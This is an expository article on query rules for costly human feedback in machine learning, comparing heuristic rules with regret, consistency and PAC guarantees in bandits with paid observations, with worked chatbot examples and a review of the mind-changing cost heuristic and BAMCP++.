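# Whether heuristic rules for querying human feedback need regret or consistency guarantees

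## Learning from feedback that has to be requested

Many machine-learning systems learn from people's judgements of their output. Content moderation tools learn from reviewers which posts break the rules, and chatbot companies pay annotators to compare replies. Collecting these judgements well costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. Nobody can afford to ask about everything, so such a system needs a query rule, a procedure for deciding when to ask for feedback, what to ask about and when to stop.

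Engineers often adopt a query rule because it seems plausible or did well in tests. Other rules come with a proven regret guarantee, which limits how much the learner can lose by following the rule, or a consistency guarantee, which establishes that the learner will get the right answer if the data keep growing. Researchers disagree about how much these guarantees matter and whether to trust a query rule without one.

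### A bandit with a price on its rewards

The simplest version of the problem is a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them learns about each machine only by playing it.

Suppose a support chatbot has two stock replies for customers locked out of their accounts. Reply A solves the problem for 70% of customers and reply B for 60%, but the operator knows neither figure. Customers leave without comment, so the operator has to pay someone to read an exchange and judge whether the reply worked. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, by Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, uses chatbots as one of its motivating examples because a chatbot must answer immediately, but only a human assessor can establish how good the answer was.

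*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) proposed a version of the bandit problem in which the learner must request feedback. In every round the learner picks an arm and earns its reward, but observes the reward only if it pays a query cost, c. Researchers still work on the problem, sometimes under other names, as in *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025).

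In an invented example, the horizon T (the number of rounds) is 10,000 customers, each solved problem adds one unit of reward, and each judgement subtracts two. Sending everyone reply B instead of reply A loses about 1,000 units. Judging every exchange uses 20,000 units, twenty times the most the operator could gain. Judging 100 exchanges for each reply uses 400 units and identifies A as the better reply roughly nine times in ten. A sensible policy therefore requests some judgements but not all, and the query rule has to find that policy without being given the 70% and 60% success rates.

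Standard bandit methods don't help much with deciding when to request feedback. They balance trying new arms against playing the arm that looks best, and they assume the learner sees the reward either way. Krueger and colleagues point out that asking to see the reward always makes the current round worse by c, so a method that selects whatever looks most promising never asks. Asking helps only in later rounds, and only if the answers change what the learner does.

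Of the three decisions in a query rule, *when to ask* is simple in this small example. If asking isn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be in the next, because the learner will have the same information and one fewer customer to benefit from any discovery. Tucker and colleagues use this to reduce the question of when to ask to the question of *when to stop*. The reduction fails when the rounds differ. For instance, if some customers write about passwords and others about refunds, a learner may know enough about passwords and still need help with refunds.

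*What to ask about* is also simple here, because the learner can ask only about the reply it has just sent. When training a language model, there is far more to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes a choice over prompts, pairs of replies and annotators, some of whom are more reliable than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on rewards inferred from people's judgements. It is still closely related to the bandit problem, because many RLHF methods treat each prompt as the context of a bandit and each possible reply as an arm.

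### Scores and preferences

A person can rate a single reply, for example from 1 to 5, or say which of two replies is better. Asking for the comparison is called a preference query. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on preferences and keep scores as supplementary information. Some interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer one reply, but developers have typically trained only on which reply was preferred.

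The two forms of feedback don't seem to be interchangeable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that annotators gave to replies one at a time with scores they gave to the same replies side by side. Over 500 comparisons, the orderings were inconsistent 58% of the time. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they have a second reply in front of them, which means that choosing the form of the question influences the answer.

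A score can serve directly as a reward. A preference needs a model to connect it to one, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one option to another a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If reply A has reward a and reply B has reward b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

With a = 2 and b = 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model predicts that about 73 out of 100 people will choose A. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, so preferences can show the differences between rewards but not their absolute levels.

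The formula also implies that it is more informative to ask about replies that are close in quality. The information that one answer carries about the difference in rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring A. This is 0.25 for two equally good replies and about 0.045 for replies whose rewards differ by 3, where 95% of people would choose the same one. If people behave as the model assumes, an answer about the first pair therefore provides more than five times as much information.

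### Rules of thumb for asking

When each reward is either a success or a failure, one can in principle calculate the best query rule by working backwards through every record of results the learner could end up with. Krueger and colleagues note that the number of such records grows as T to the power 2K, where K is the number of arms. With two replies (K = 2) and 10,000 customers (T = 10,000), that is on the order of 10^16 records. They conclude that "we have to rely on heuristics".

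A heuristic, in this context, is a rule that people adopt because it is plausible or works in tests, without a theorem bounding its errors. Three of them recur throughout the literature:

- Ask where uncertainty is greatest: Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, requested labels for the news headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to a category lay nearest to one half.
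- Ask where models disagree: Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, sampled sixteen replies to each prompt and requested a judgement on the pair about which 100 variants of a reward model differed most.
- Stop when another answer is unlikely to change the choice: Krueger and colleagues had the learner stop paying once overturning its current favourite would cost more than it was worth.

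Whether a query rule is a heuristic depends on the setting. Querying where models disagree goes back to query by committee, a method from 1992. In the simple version that *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes, the learner draws two hypotheses at random from those that fit the labels so far, and requests a new label only if the two disagree. A theorem supports that version, while the support for the version with 100 reward models and a large language model is experimental. Some recent papers offer both kinds of rule. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents one method with a guarantee on the number of labels it needs and, for practical use, a greedy method that relies on a new uncertainty heuristic.

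### The case for requiring guarantees

The argument for demanding a theorem has four premises.

1. An adaptive query rule controls which evidence the learner will see.
2. An early error can therefore be permanent and leave no trace in the data.
3. Finitely many tests cannot exclude such an error.
4. A theorem can.

A query rule differs from a random opinion poll because the learner controls which evidence it receives. A larger random sample tends to correct a pollster's unlucky draw, but a learner that picks its own questions has no such assurance. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that actively chosen examples no longer follow the distribution of the population, which biases ordinary estimates made from them. In RLHF the learner has even more control, because it also generates the material. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that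 the learner both influences which data exist and decides which of them people will label.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a standard example of a permanent error that also applies to the support chatbot. Suppose a judge assesses each reply once, and the chatbot then always sends the reply with the better average so far. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that A fails its one trial while B passes. A's average is then zero, and B's stays above zero because it includes a success, so the chatbot sends B, the worse reply, forever. Paying a judge to read every later exchange would not correct the error, because those exchanges all use B. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) explains that an arm's score does not change while the rule is not selecting that arm.

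The operator would find nothing odd in the records, either. They show a reply that works 60% of the time and another that failed when someone tried it, as one would expect if B were better. Slivkins and colleagues call this kind of false picture a decoy. It identifies the wrong arm as best but has the correct success rate for that arm, so further play never reveals the error. The operator also cannot safely estimate performance from the labels the rule collected. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) found that such estimates can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how the rule selected its examples.

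Dijkstra (1972) made this claim about testing in *The Humble Programmer*, arguing that tests can reveal bugs in a program but cannot establish that it has none. A function with finitely many inputs is an exception, discussed in the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, because one can try them all. The chatbot's rule cannot be tested exhaustively, because the true success rates could be any two numbers between 0 and 1. The customers' outcomes are also random, so the same rule on the same problem can succeed in one run and fail in the next. A failure that occurs in one run out of a hundred has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 test runs.

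A worst-case bound on regret holds for every problem in a stated class, including the ones nobody thought to simulate, which gives it an advantage over testing. It may not rule out every individual mistake, but it limits the loss from mistakes on average or with high probability. Its weakness is that it may not hold for problems outside that class.

### The case against

The opposing argument is that theorems rest on assumptions that people do not satisfy, whereas tests measure what will actually be used. This argument is at least as old as uncertainty sampling. When Lewis and Gale wrote in 1994, there was already a proof that, under certain conditions, the number of labels query by committee requests grows only logarithmically with the number of examples it examines, while its error falls almost as fast as if it had requested every label. But the conditions included noise-free data and the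 existence of a perfect classifier, which Lewis and Gale considered "problematic for real world tasks". They used a heuristic instead, acknowledged its "several theoretical failings", and reported that it reduced the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 500.

The objection is stronger when the feedback comes from people. As Liu and colleagues note, the basic Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators as sharing a single set of preferences, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values. Annotators may not even have stable preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites psychological research indicating that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the result depends on how they are asked. If so, a theorem about Bradley–Terry respondents may be correct but of little use for understanding an operator's actual annotators.

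Guarantees can also have drawbacks. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the exploration that keeps a learner from getting stuck can be wasteful and risky for the current user, while most of the benefit goes to later users. An operator with 10,000 customers might reasonably prefer a rule that usually does better to one that is safe in the limit.

On this view, heuristic query rules should be tested by comparing them with a baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests, for language models, whether uncertainty-based selection of preference pairs consistently improves on random selection with the same budget. Asghari and colleagues report that their complete method, of which the disagreement rule is one part, needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match a conventional method trained on 200,000, a result they could not have derived from any existing theorem.

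But that experiment simulated the human judgements. A large reward model trained on real human feedback scored the replies, and the experimenters then drew each choice from the Bradley–Terry formula. The test therefore relied on the same assumption that critics object to in the proofs. Testing with real annotators has the strongest claim to measure "the thing actually used", but it also costs the most.

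Both arguments are plausible, and they conflict less than they seem to. An operator could accept the whole argument about decoys and permanent errors and still doubt that any available theorem applies to human annotators. How much weight to give each argument depends on what the guarantees cover, how badly they fail when people depart from the assumptions, and how closely a practical test can resemble real use.

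## What regret and consistency guarantees say

A query rule can have one guarantee and lack another that sounds almost the same. The definitions below are for a bandit with K arms with average rewards μ_1 to μ_K. The largest average reward is μ*, and the gap Δ_i = μ* − μ_i is the average loss from playing arm i once instead of the best arm. For the support chatbot, reply A is the best arm, with μ* = 0.7, and the gap for reply B is 0.1.

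### Cumulative regret

Cumulative regret, which most papers just call regret, is the expected loss over all T rounds:

R(T) = Tμ* − E[total reward] = Σ Δ_i E[N_i(T)],

where N_i(T) is the number of times the learner plays arm i. The second form shows that regret depends only on how often the learner plays each worse arm and how much worse that arm is. Where feedback has a price, Krueger and colleagues add c for every reward the learner pays to see.

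If the operator follows the earlier plan of spending 400 units to judge 100 exchanges for each reply, then sends whichever did better, the regret is about 480 units. Always sending B gives a regret of 1,000, and alternating between the replies and judging everything gives 20,500. The 480 includes the 400 spent on judging and 10 lost by sending B to 100 customers during the trial. The remainder, about 67 on average, comes from the roughly 7% chance that B does better in the trial by luck and the other 9,800 customers get the worse reply.

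Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T tends to zero as T grows. The 100-judgement plan fails this test, because a 7% chance of being stuck with B adds an average of 0.007 units of regret per customer, no matter how many customers there are. Judging √T exchanges for each reply passes, because the trial gets longer as T grows. But with 10,000 customers √T is 100, so the two plans are identical, and an operator who will only ever have 10,000 customers gains nothing by choosing the one with the guarantee.

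### Worst-case, instance-dependent and Bayesian bounds

A worst-case bound has the form R(T) ≤ C·T^p, with the same C and p for every problem in the class. An instance-dependent bound has the form R(T) ≤ C(problem)·f(T), where C(problem) can be very large for a hard problem.

In an ordinary bandit, where feedback is free, the best possible worst-case rate is √(KT), but on any fixed problem regret can grow as slowly as log T. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that it cannot grow more slowly than that for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem. In the limit,

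R(T)/ln T ≥ Σ Δ_i / KL(i, best),

where the sum is over the worse arms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much evidence one play of arm i provides that it is not as good as the best arm. For success rates of 60% and 70% it is about 0.023, so the limit is about 4.4 ln T. At T = 10,000 this comes to 41 units, or about 410 customers receiving reply B. The result holds only in the limit, though, and at practical horizons a rule's regret can be well below that figure.

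The logarithmic and square-root rates are compatible because the logarithmic bound has the gap in its denominator. Ignoring constants, the bound is (ln T)/Δ, which at T = 10,000 is 92 for a gap of 0.1 and 9,200 for a gap of 0.001. The second figure is useless, since playing the worse arm in every round would lose only TΔ = 10. The hardest problems have gaps in between. At a gap of about 0.03, (ln T)/Δ and TΔ are both about 300, which is √(T ln T), the worst-case rate apart from a logarithmic factor.

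| Rate, before constants | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln T | 9 | 14 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Krueger and colleagues place worst-case regret over T rounds in the √T class for ordinary bandits and the T^(2/3) class for bandits with costly observations. The table suggests that costly feedback makes this regret nearly five times larger at 10,000 rounds and ten times larger at a million, although constant factors could easily change the first figure.

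Bayesian regret averages R(T) over a prior, which describes how likely each problem is. A worst-case bound also limits Bayesian regret for every prior on the same class. The reverse isn't true, because a rule can have low Bayesian regret but do badly on problems the prior makes unlikely. A rule is Bayes-optimal if no other rule has lower Bayesian regret, and asymptotically Bayes-optimal if the ratio of its Bayesian regret to the lowest possible tends to one as T grows. This weaker property is useful because exact optimality usually takes too much computation. *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Lai, 1987) showed that simple rules based on confidence bounds are asymptotically optimal from both the Bayesian and the frequentist points of view. In its simulations, they also did well at moderate horizons.

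### Three meanings of "consistent"

In statistics, an estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. For a bandit, this means the estimated average reward of each arm i converges to its true value, μ_i.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, call a family of strategies for picking the best arm "consistent" if, on every problem in the class, the probability of picking the wrong arm tends to zero as the number of observations grows. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) adds the term "exponentially consistent" for strategies whose error probability falls to zero exponentially fast.

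The third meaning is about regret. Lai and Robbins call a rule consistent if its average reward per round tends to μ*, which means its regret is sublinear on each problem. Their lower bound needs a stronger condition, that R(T)/T^a tends to zero for every a > 0, and later textbooks use "consistent policy" for this stronger condition. Even this condition is quite permissive, since a rule could send reply B to its first billion customers and still meet it.

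The following cases separate the meanings:

- **Alternating between A and B forever and seeing every result.** Both estimates converge, and so does the choice if someone asks for a recommendation. But half the customers get reply B, so regret is linear even if the feedback is free.
- **Judging a fixed number of exchanges and committing.** The estimates stop at whatever the trial produced. Reply A might have an estimated success rate of 76% forever, which does no harm if B's estimate is lower. The regret for 10,000 customers can be low, as in the plan above, with both estimates wrong.
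- **Using lenient judges.** If judges inflate both success rates by ten percentage points, the estimates tend to 80% and 70% and are never right, but the choice still converges to A. Preference queries have a similar property, because they show only differences between rewards.

A rule that Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952 gives both consistent estimates and sublinear regret. It plays the arm with the better average so far, except at rounds fixed in advance, when it must play a specified arm. Lai and Robbins require these forced rounds to become steadily rarer but never stop. For example, one could force reply A at customers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reply B at the customer after each of these. Each reply would then be forced about 100 times among 10,000 customers. The greedy chatbot in the earlier example, which dropped reply A after one failed trial, would have to try A again at customer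 4 and would eventually correct its error. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024), this strategy became the prototype for a class of rules in control engineering.

With this schedule, Robbins's rule is consistent in the 1985 sense but not in the later textbook sense, because the number of forced plays of the worse reply grows like √T, which is sublinear but faster than T^0.1.

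### Choosing one option at the end

Sometimes the losses during learning don't matter. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a cosmetic cream. Patients in the trial suffer if they get the wrong treatment, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company tests several formulas first and then sells one, and it cares about how good that one is. The suitable measure is simple regret,

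r(T) = μ* − E[average reward of the arm recommended after T rounds].

A company that collects preferences, trains a model and then releases it is closer to the cosmetics company.

Best-arm identification uses a stricter measure, the probability that the recommended arm isn't the best. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that this probability is always an upper bound on simple regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it can be much larger. If reply B worked 69.9% of the time, an operator running a modest trial would choose it nearly half the time, but the simple regret could never exceed 0.001. Simple regret seems the more sensible target for an operator who wants a good reply and doesn't mind which.

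Best-arm identification has two versions, which differ in when the learner stops. With a fixed budget, the number of observations is set in advance and the goal is to minimise the chance of error. With fixed confidence, the learner stops once it can guarantee an error probability of at most δ, and the goal is to get there with as few observations as possible. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) presents a strategy, Track-and-Stop, that asymptotically needs the fewest observations possible.

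In a classical test where the two averages are known and only their order is in doubt, stopping adaptively needs about a quarter as many observations on average as a fixed budget. But Kaufmann and colleagues showed that, as the permitted error becomes small, this saving disappears for two arms with normally distributed rewards and unknown averages. For success-or-failure rewards, fixed confidence requires more observations than a fixed budget.

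### Why low cumulative regret hurts the final choice

A rule with low cumulative regret soon stops playing arms that look bad, so it learns little about them. Bubeck and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose a rule guarantees regret of at most C·g(T) on every problem with success-or-failure rewards, where C may depend on the problem. Then for any three or more arms with different success rates, none of them 100%, the arms can be ordered so that

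r(T) ≥ (Δ/2)·exp(−D·g(T)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. For the rules with the best regret, g(T) is ln T, so simple regret cannot fall faster than some power of T. If the learner instead plays every arm equally often and recommends the one with the best average, simple regret falls exponentially.

The proof uses the case where the best and worst arms have both produced only failures, so the learner cannot tell them apart. This case becomes exponentially less likely with each play of those arms, but a low-regret rule rarely plays an arm that keeps failing, so the probability stays relatively high.

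A rough calculation for the chatbot shows the size of the effect. The theorem itself needs a third reply, but the mechanism is the same. If the operator can judge 2,000 exchanges before choosing a reply for good, and tests each reply in 1,000 of them, the chance of choosing B is about one in a million. A rule with nearly the lowest possible regret would use B only about 340 times, and if that split were fixed in advance, the chance of choosing B would be about 3 in 10,000. The even split loses 66 more units during the test because more customers get B, so it is better overall only if more than about 2.4 million later customers will receive the chosen reply. If paid raters read the test exchanges and no customer is affected, the even split doesn't have this extra loss.

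So it matters whether the people who provide feedback are also the people the system serves. Krueger and colleagues note that the query cost, c, has a similar effect. When c is zero, a bandit with costly observations is an ordinary bandit. When c is much larger than the gaps between arms, the loss from trying a bad arm is tiny compared with the query cost, and the problem becomes one of identifying the best arm. At moderate values of c, a rule has to balance minimizing regret with identifying the best arm.

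The conflict is limited. Bubeck and colleagues stress that their theorem is about large T. In simulations with 20 arms, a standard low-regret rule had lower simple regret than the even split at moderate horizons, because the even split gives each arm only a twentieth of the plays. The two approaches also have almost the same worst-case simple regret, about √(K/T) apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner picks its final arm at random, in proportion to how often it played each one, simple regret equals R(T)/T, so low cumulative regret always provides some protection. For example, a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds gives a simple regret of 0.01.

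### Counting mistakes

"Probably approximately correct", or PAC, also has more than one meaning. In best-arm identification it means that the final answer is right (or nearly right) with probability at least 1 − δ. In reinforcement learning it usually limits the number of bad rounds. Let N_ε be the number of rounds, in a run that never ends, in which the learner's choice is worse than the best by more than ε. A rule is (ε, δ)-PAC if

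P(N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial that may depend on the size of the problem but not on the number of rounds.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proved that no rule can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound, for small ε, on every two-armed bandit with success-or-failure rewards. Suppose reply A works 70% of the time and reply B works 60% of the time, and there is some chance that the chatbot sends B only finitely often. If B instead works 80% of the time, the early results that made the chatbot abandon B are less likely but still possible, and after them it would send A forever, losing an average of 0.1 successes per customer. To have sublinear regret in both cases, it must keep returning to B, but a PAC bound forbids that when B is worse. A learner that knows its horizon T can avoid this conflict, because it can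 make the chance of error small enough for that T and then stop exploring.

The plan with 100 judgements per reply illustrates the conflict. With 93% probability, no more than 100 customers ever receive B and the total loss is 410, even if there are a billion customers. That is an excellent PAC guarantee for this pair of replies, and a good high-probability bound on regret. The expected regret is nevertheless linear because of the other 7%. Someone who sees the word "regret" in a theorem should therefore check whether it bounds the average or holds only with high probability. (A bound on the average can in turn hide rare but very large losses.)

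A PAC bound implies only a weak regret bound. If F is about 1/ε², the learner may make 1/ε² serious mistakes and then lose ε in every later round, for a total of about 1/ε² + εT. With T = 10,000, the two terms are equal at ε ≈ 0.046, where each is about 464. Choosing ε this way gives regret of order T^(2/3), whereas good rules achieve √T, and the guarantee holds only for the T used to choose ε. If the learner keeps the same ε forever, regret grows linearly with T.

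The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because a rule with very low regret can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. Regret also measures only the total loss, and Dann and colleagues object that in medicine this treats a few severe complications like many minor side effects. They propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, in which the limit on N_ε holds for all ε at once with probability 1 − δ. It implies that the learner converges to the best choice with that probability, and with a suitable F it also gives √T regret. They achieve both by using confidence intervals that shrink at the rate √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of observations. Many other rules use √(ln T / n), where T is the number of rounds so far, so their intervals widen while an arm goes unplayed and the learner tries every arm, even the bad ones, infinitely often.

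### How a regret proof works

Most regret proofs rely centrally on confidence intervals. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the proofs for several well-known rules share one structure. These rules play the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the arm's average so far plus a radius. After m observations, a typical radius is √(2 ln T / m). The standard argument for a worst-case bound has four steps.

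1. **The intervals hold.** With high probability, every arm's true average is within one radius of its estimate throughout the run. This assumes that the rewards of an arm are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and usually that they are bounded or have thin tails.
2. **Optimism limits the loss in each round.** The best arm's upper bound is at least μ*. The chosen arm has an upper bound at least as high, and its true average is at most two radii below that. The loss is therefore at most two radii. This assumes that the feedback measures the reward the operator cares about.
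3. **The widths add up slowly.** The sum of 1/√m over N observations is at most 2√N, so the total loss over K arms is at most about 4√(2KT ln T). This assumes a finite number of arms and an observation after every play.
4. **Failures are cheap.** If the intervals fail with probability 1/T and no round can lose more than 1, failures add at most 1 to the expected regret. This assumes bounded losses.

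The third step fails when observations are costly, because the radius shrinks only when the learner requests one. Human feedback also makes the first two steps less reliable, since annotators may change their standards or judge something other than what the operator wants.

Krishnamurthy gets the logarithmic rate by replacing the sum with a different argument. Once a worse arm's radius is below a quarter of its gap, the learner plays that arm again only if one of the confidence intervals has failed. The number of times it plays the arm is therefore at most a constant multiple of (ln T)/Δ².

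Both theorems are correct, but their constants make them uninformative for this operator. For the chatbot with free feedback, the worst-case bound in step 3 is about 2,400 units, although always sending reply B would lose only 1,000. With the constants in Krishnamurthy's proof, the logarithmic bound limits the use of reply B to about 32,000 customers, but there are only 10,000. That bound becomes informative only at a horizon of about 36,000 customers. Even if a rule came with either guarantee, the operator would still need a simulation to predict its losses.

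Errors in the model can be more damaging than loose constants. Some rules need fewer observations because they assume that rewards are a linear function of known features of each arm. Krishnamurthy notes that the standard versions of these rules have linear regret if the true rewards can depart from this model without limit. Suitable rules have logarithmic regret if each arm's modelling error is less than half of its gap. If reply A succeeds 70% of the time and reply B 60%, the model for reply B would have to be accurate to within five percentage points.

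## Paying to see the reward: from an unproved rule to matching bounds

Researchers have compared heuristic and proved query rules on the bandit problem with costly observations, which makes it an unusually direct test of whether rules with proofs perform better. The first rule, from 2016, was unproved. Over the next ten years, other researchers worked out how low regret can go and built rules that come close to that limit in theory. At the horizons they tested, though, unproved rules often did as well or better.

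### Why the standard methods never ask

A query always lowers the value of the current round by c, so an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule never makes one. The rule acts as if its optimistic estimates were the true success rates, and a learner that knew the true rates would have no reason to query. For example, if the optimistic success rates are 90% for A and 80% for B, and c is 2, sending A without a query is worth 0.9, while sending A and querying for a judgement is worth −1.1.

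Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. It draws a set of success rates at random from those that fit the data and acts as if the draw were correct. Schulze and Evans (2018) add in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that plain trial and error is no better, because a learner that tries actions with and without queries soon learns to avoid the queries.

A more sensible approach is to estimate what an answer is worth. The simplest way is to pay if the expected improvement from one more answer exceeds c, but this rule stops too soon. Suppose judges have assessed each reply nine times and found five successes for A and three for B. The operator estimates each success rate as (successes + ½)/(judgements + 1), a common way to avoid estimates of exactly zero or one, and gets 55% for A and 35% for B. One more answer could lower A to 50% or raise B to 41%, and A would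 still be ahead. Even four more answers could at most produce a tie. The rule therefore values the next four answers at nothing, although there is about a 17% chance that B is the better reply.

Economists have known about this effect since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains that each choice is best for a whole region of beliefs, so information that moves a belief only slightly within its region has no value. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) notes that this causes difficulties for algorithms that pick the best of several alternatives. The usual assumption of diminishing returns does not hold, and the fifth answer can be worth more than the first. A query rule therefore has to consider several answers together.

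### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule that does this with very little computation. Their mind-changing cost heuristic pays for an observation if and only if

c × m < α × R,

where m estimates how many queries in a row it would take to overturn the learner's current favourite, and R is the expected regret of committing to that favourite now for all the remaining rounds. The constant α is a setting that the user chooses. When the inequality holds, a standard bandit method picks the arm. When it fails, the learner plays its favourite for the rest of the run and never pays again.

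The estimate of m is

m = max{1, ⌈2 × min ((n_i + 1) × gap_i)²⌉},

where n_i is the number of times the learner has observed arm i, gap_i is the estimated gap between that arm and the favourite, and the minimum is over the other arms. Krueger and colleagues don't derive this formula, but it looks like random-walk reasoning. To overturn an average of n results, the running total has to drift by roughly n times the gap, and a random walk needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance.

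The rule works out as follows for two arms with an estimated gap of 0.2, a query cost of 2 and 10,000 rounds left. The expected regrets are rough figures based on a normal approximation.

| Observations per arm | m | c × m | R | Decision with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 16 | about 190 | Ask |
| 99 | 800 | 1,600 | about 0.4 | Commit |

In the first row, looking one step ahead found no reason to ask, but the heuristic keeps asking because it compares 16 units with 190. If the estimated gap stayed at 0.2, the heuristic would commit after about 20 observations per arm with α = 1, and after about 10 with α = 0.1. Reducing α tenfold only halves the number of questions, but it raises the chance of having the wrong favourite when the heuristic commits from about 9% to about 16%.

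Krueger and colleagues wanted such a rule to achieve the best possible regret rate with query costs included, perform well in practice, and run in constant or linear time. They also hoped it would work when queries are free or very expensive. They did not prove that their heuristic achieves the best possible regret rate.

A proof may have been closer than it seemed, because *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) had already presented an algorithm for a related problem. With K arms, the algorithm's regret is of order (cK ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), plus a smaller term. The paper also proved that no algorithm could improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In that problem, an adversary can set the rewards, and the learner can pay to see the rewards of arms it did not play. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations*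 also allows such payments. They wouldn't suit the chatbot, because nobody can judge how a customer would have responded to a reply that the chatbot never sent. Krueger and colleagues do not cite the 2014 paper.

Their evidence for the second aim was experimental. They ran the heuristic on success-or-failure arms for 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50, against three alternatives:

- a "knowledge gradient" rule, which estimates the value of several further answers at once
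- a rule that asks with probability 1/t in round t
- a standard bandit method that stops asking once it is selecting only one arm.

The last two ignore the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result. Krueger and colleagues write that the heuristic "never quite beats the other algorithms", but it was more robust when the cost changed. In a separate test with six arms and c = 2, it had slightly lower regret than a rule with a preset stopping time, and it was much less sensitive to α than that rule was to the stopping time. These are modest results on a few problems, and Krueger and colleagues describe their experiments as limited in scope. The results suggest that the heuristic is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know in advance how expensive feedback will be relative to the stakes.

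### A convergence proof that made little difference

Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the best possible rule. Working backwards through every possible record of results takes too long, but a computer can sample some of them. They started from BAMCP, an existing tree-search algorithm designed for problems where the learner sees every reward. Before each decision, BAMCP repeatedly draws a possible set of success rates from the learner's beliefs and simulates the rest of the run. It stores the results in a tree of possible histories and runs more simulations on the branches that have done well. Beyond the edge of the tree, a fast substitute policy plays out the remaining rounds.

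BAMCP's decisions provably converge in probability to those of the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations tends to infinity, and Schulze and Evans found that this still held when they added query costs. They tested it on two arms with success rates of 20% and 80%, a query cost of 0.5 and 200,000 simulations. With a horizon of 30 rounds, BAMCP almost never queried, although a Bayes-optimal learner always queries the first few rewards. With 50 rounds, it queried with low probability. Over a range of horizons, its total reward was closer to that of random play than to that of the best policy.

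Schulze and Evans blame a vicious circle. The substitute policy learns only from real observations, so it learns nothing until the learner makes real queries. The learner does so only if simulated queries lead to higher simulated rewards, but the substitute policy ignores what those queries reveal. If one simulated arm succeeded ten times out of ten, the substitute policy would still be just as likely to choose the other one. In most simulations, queries therefore seem only to reduce the total reward. The theorem is still true, since enough simulations would correct the estimates, but 200,000 were too few.

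The improved version, BAMCP++, makes two changes. It collects several simulations at the edge of the tree before deciding which branches to pursue, so one unlucky simulation is less likely to rule out querying. It also lets the substitute policy learn from simulated answers. On the same two arms, BAMCP++ came close to the score of a learner that pays for three observations and then plays perfectly, when the horizon was longer than about 15 rounds.

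BAMCP and BAMCP++ have the same guarantee, so their theorems gave no reason to prefer either one. In the experiment, however, BAMCP hardly ever asked to see the reward, while BAMCP++ was nearly optimal. The experiment also revealed the fault in BAMCP that Schulze and Evans then fixed.

They did not run the 2016 heuristic on this small problem, but Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) later did in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*. The heuristic outperformed BAMCP++. Both came close to the three-query score at longer horizons, but the heuristic also did so at shorter ones, where BAMCP++ did no better than chance. The heuristic also needs one line of arithmetic per decision, compared with 200,000 simulations for BAMCP++.

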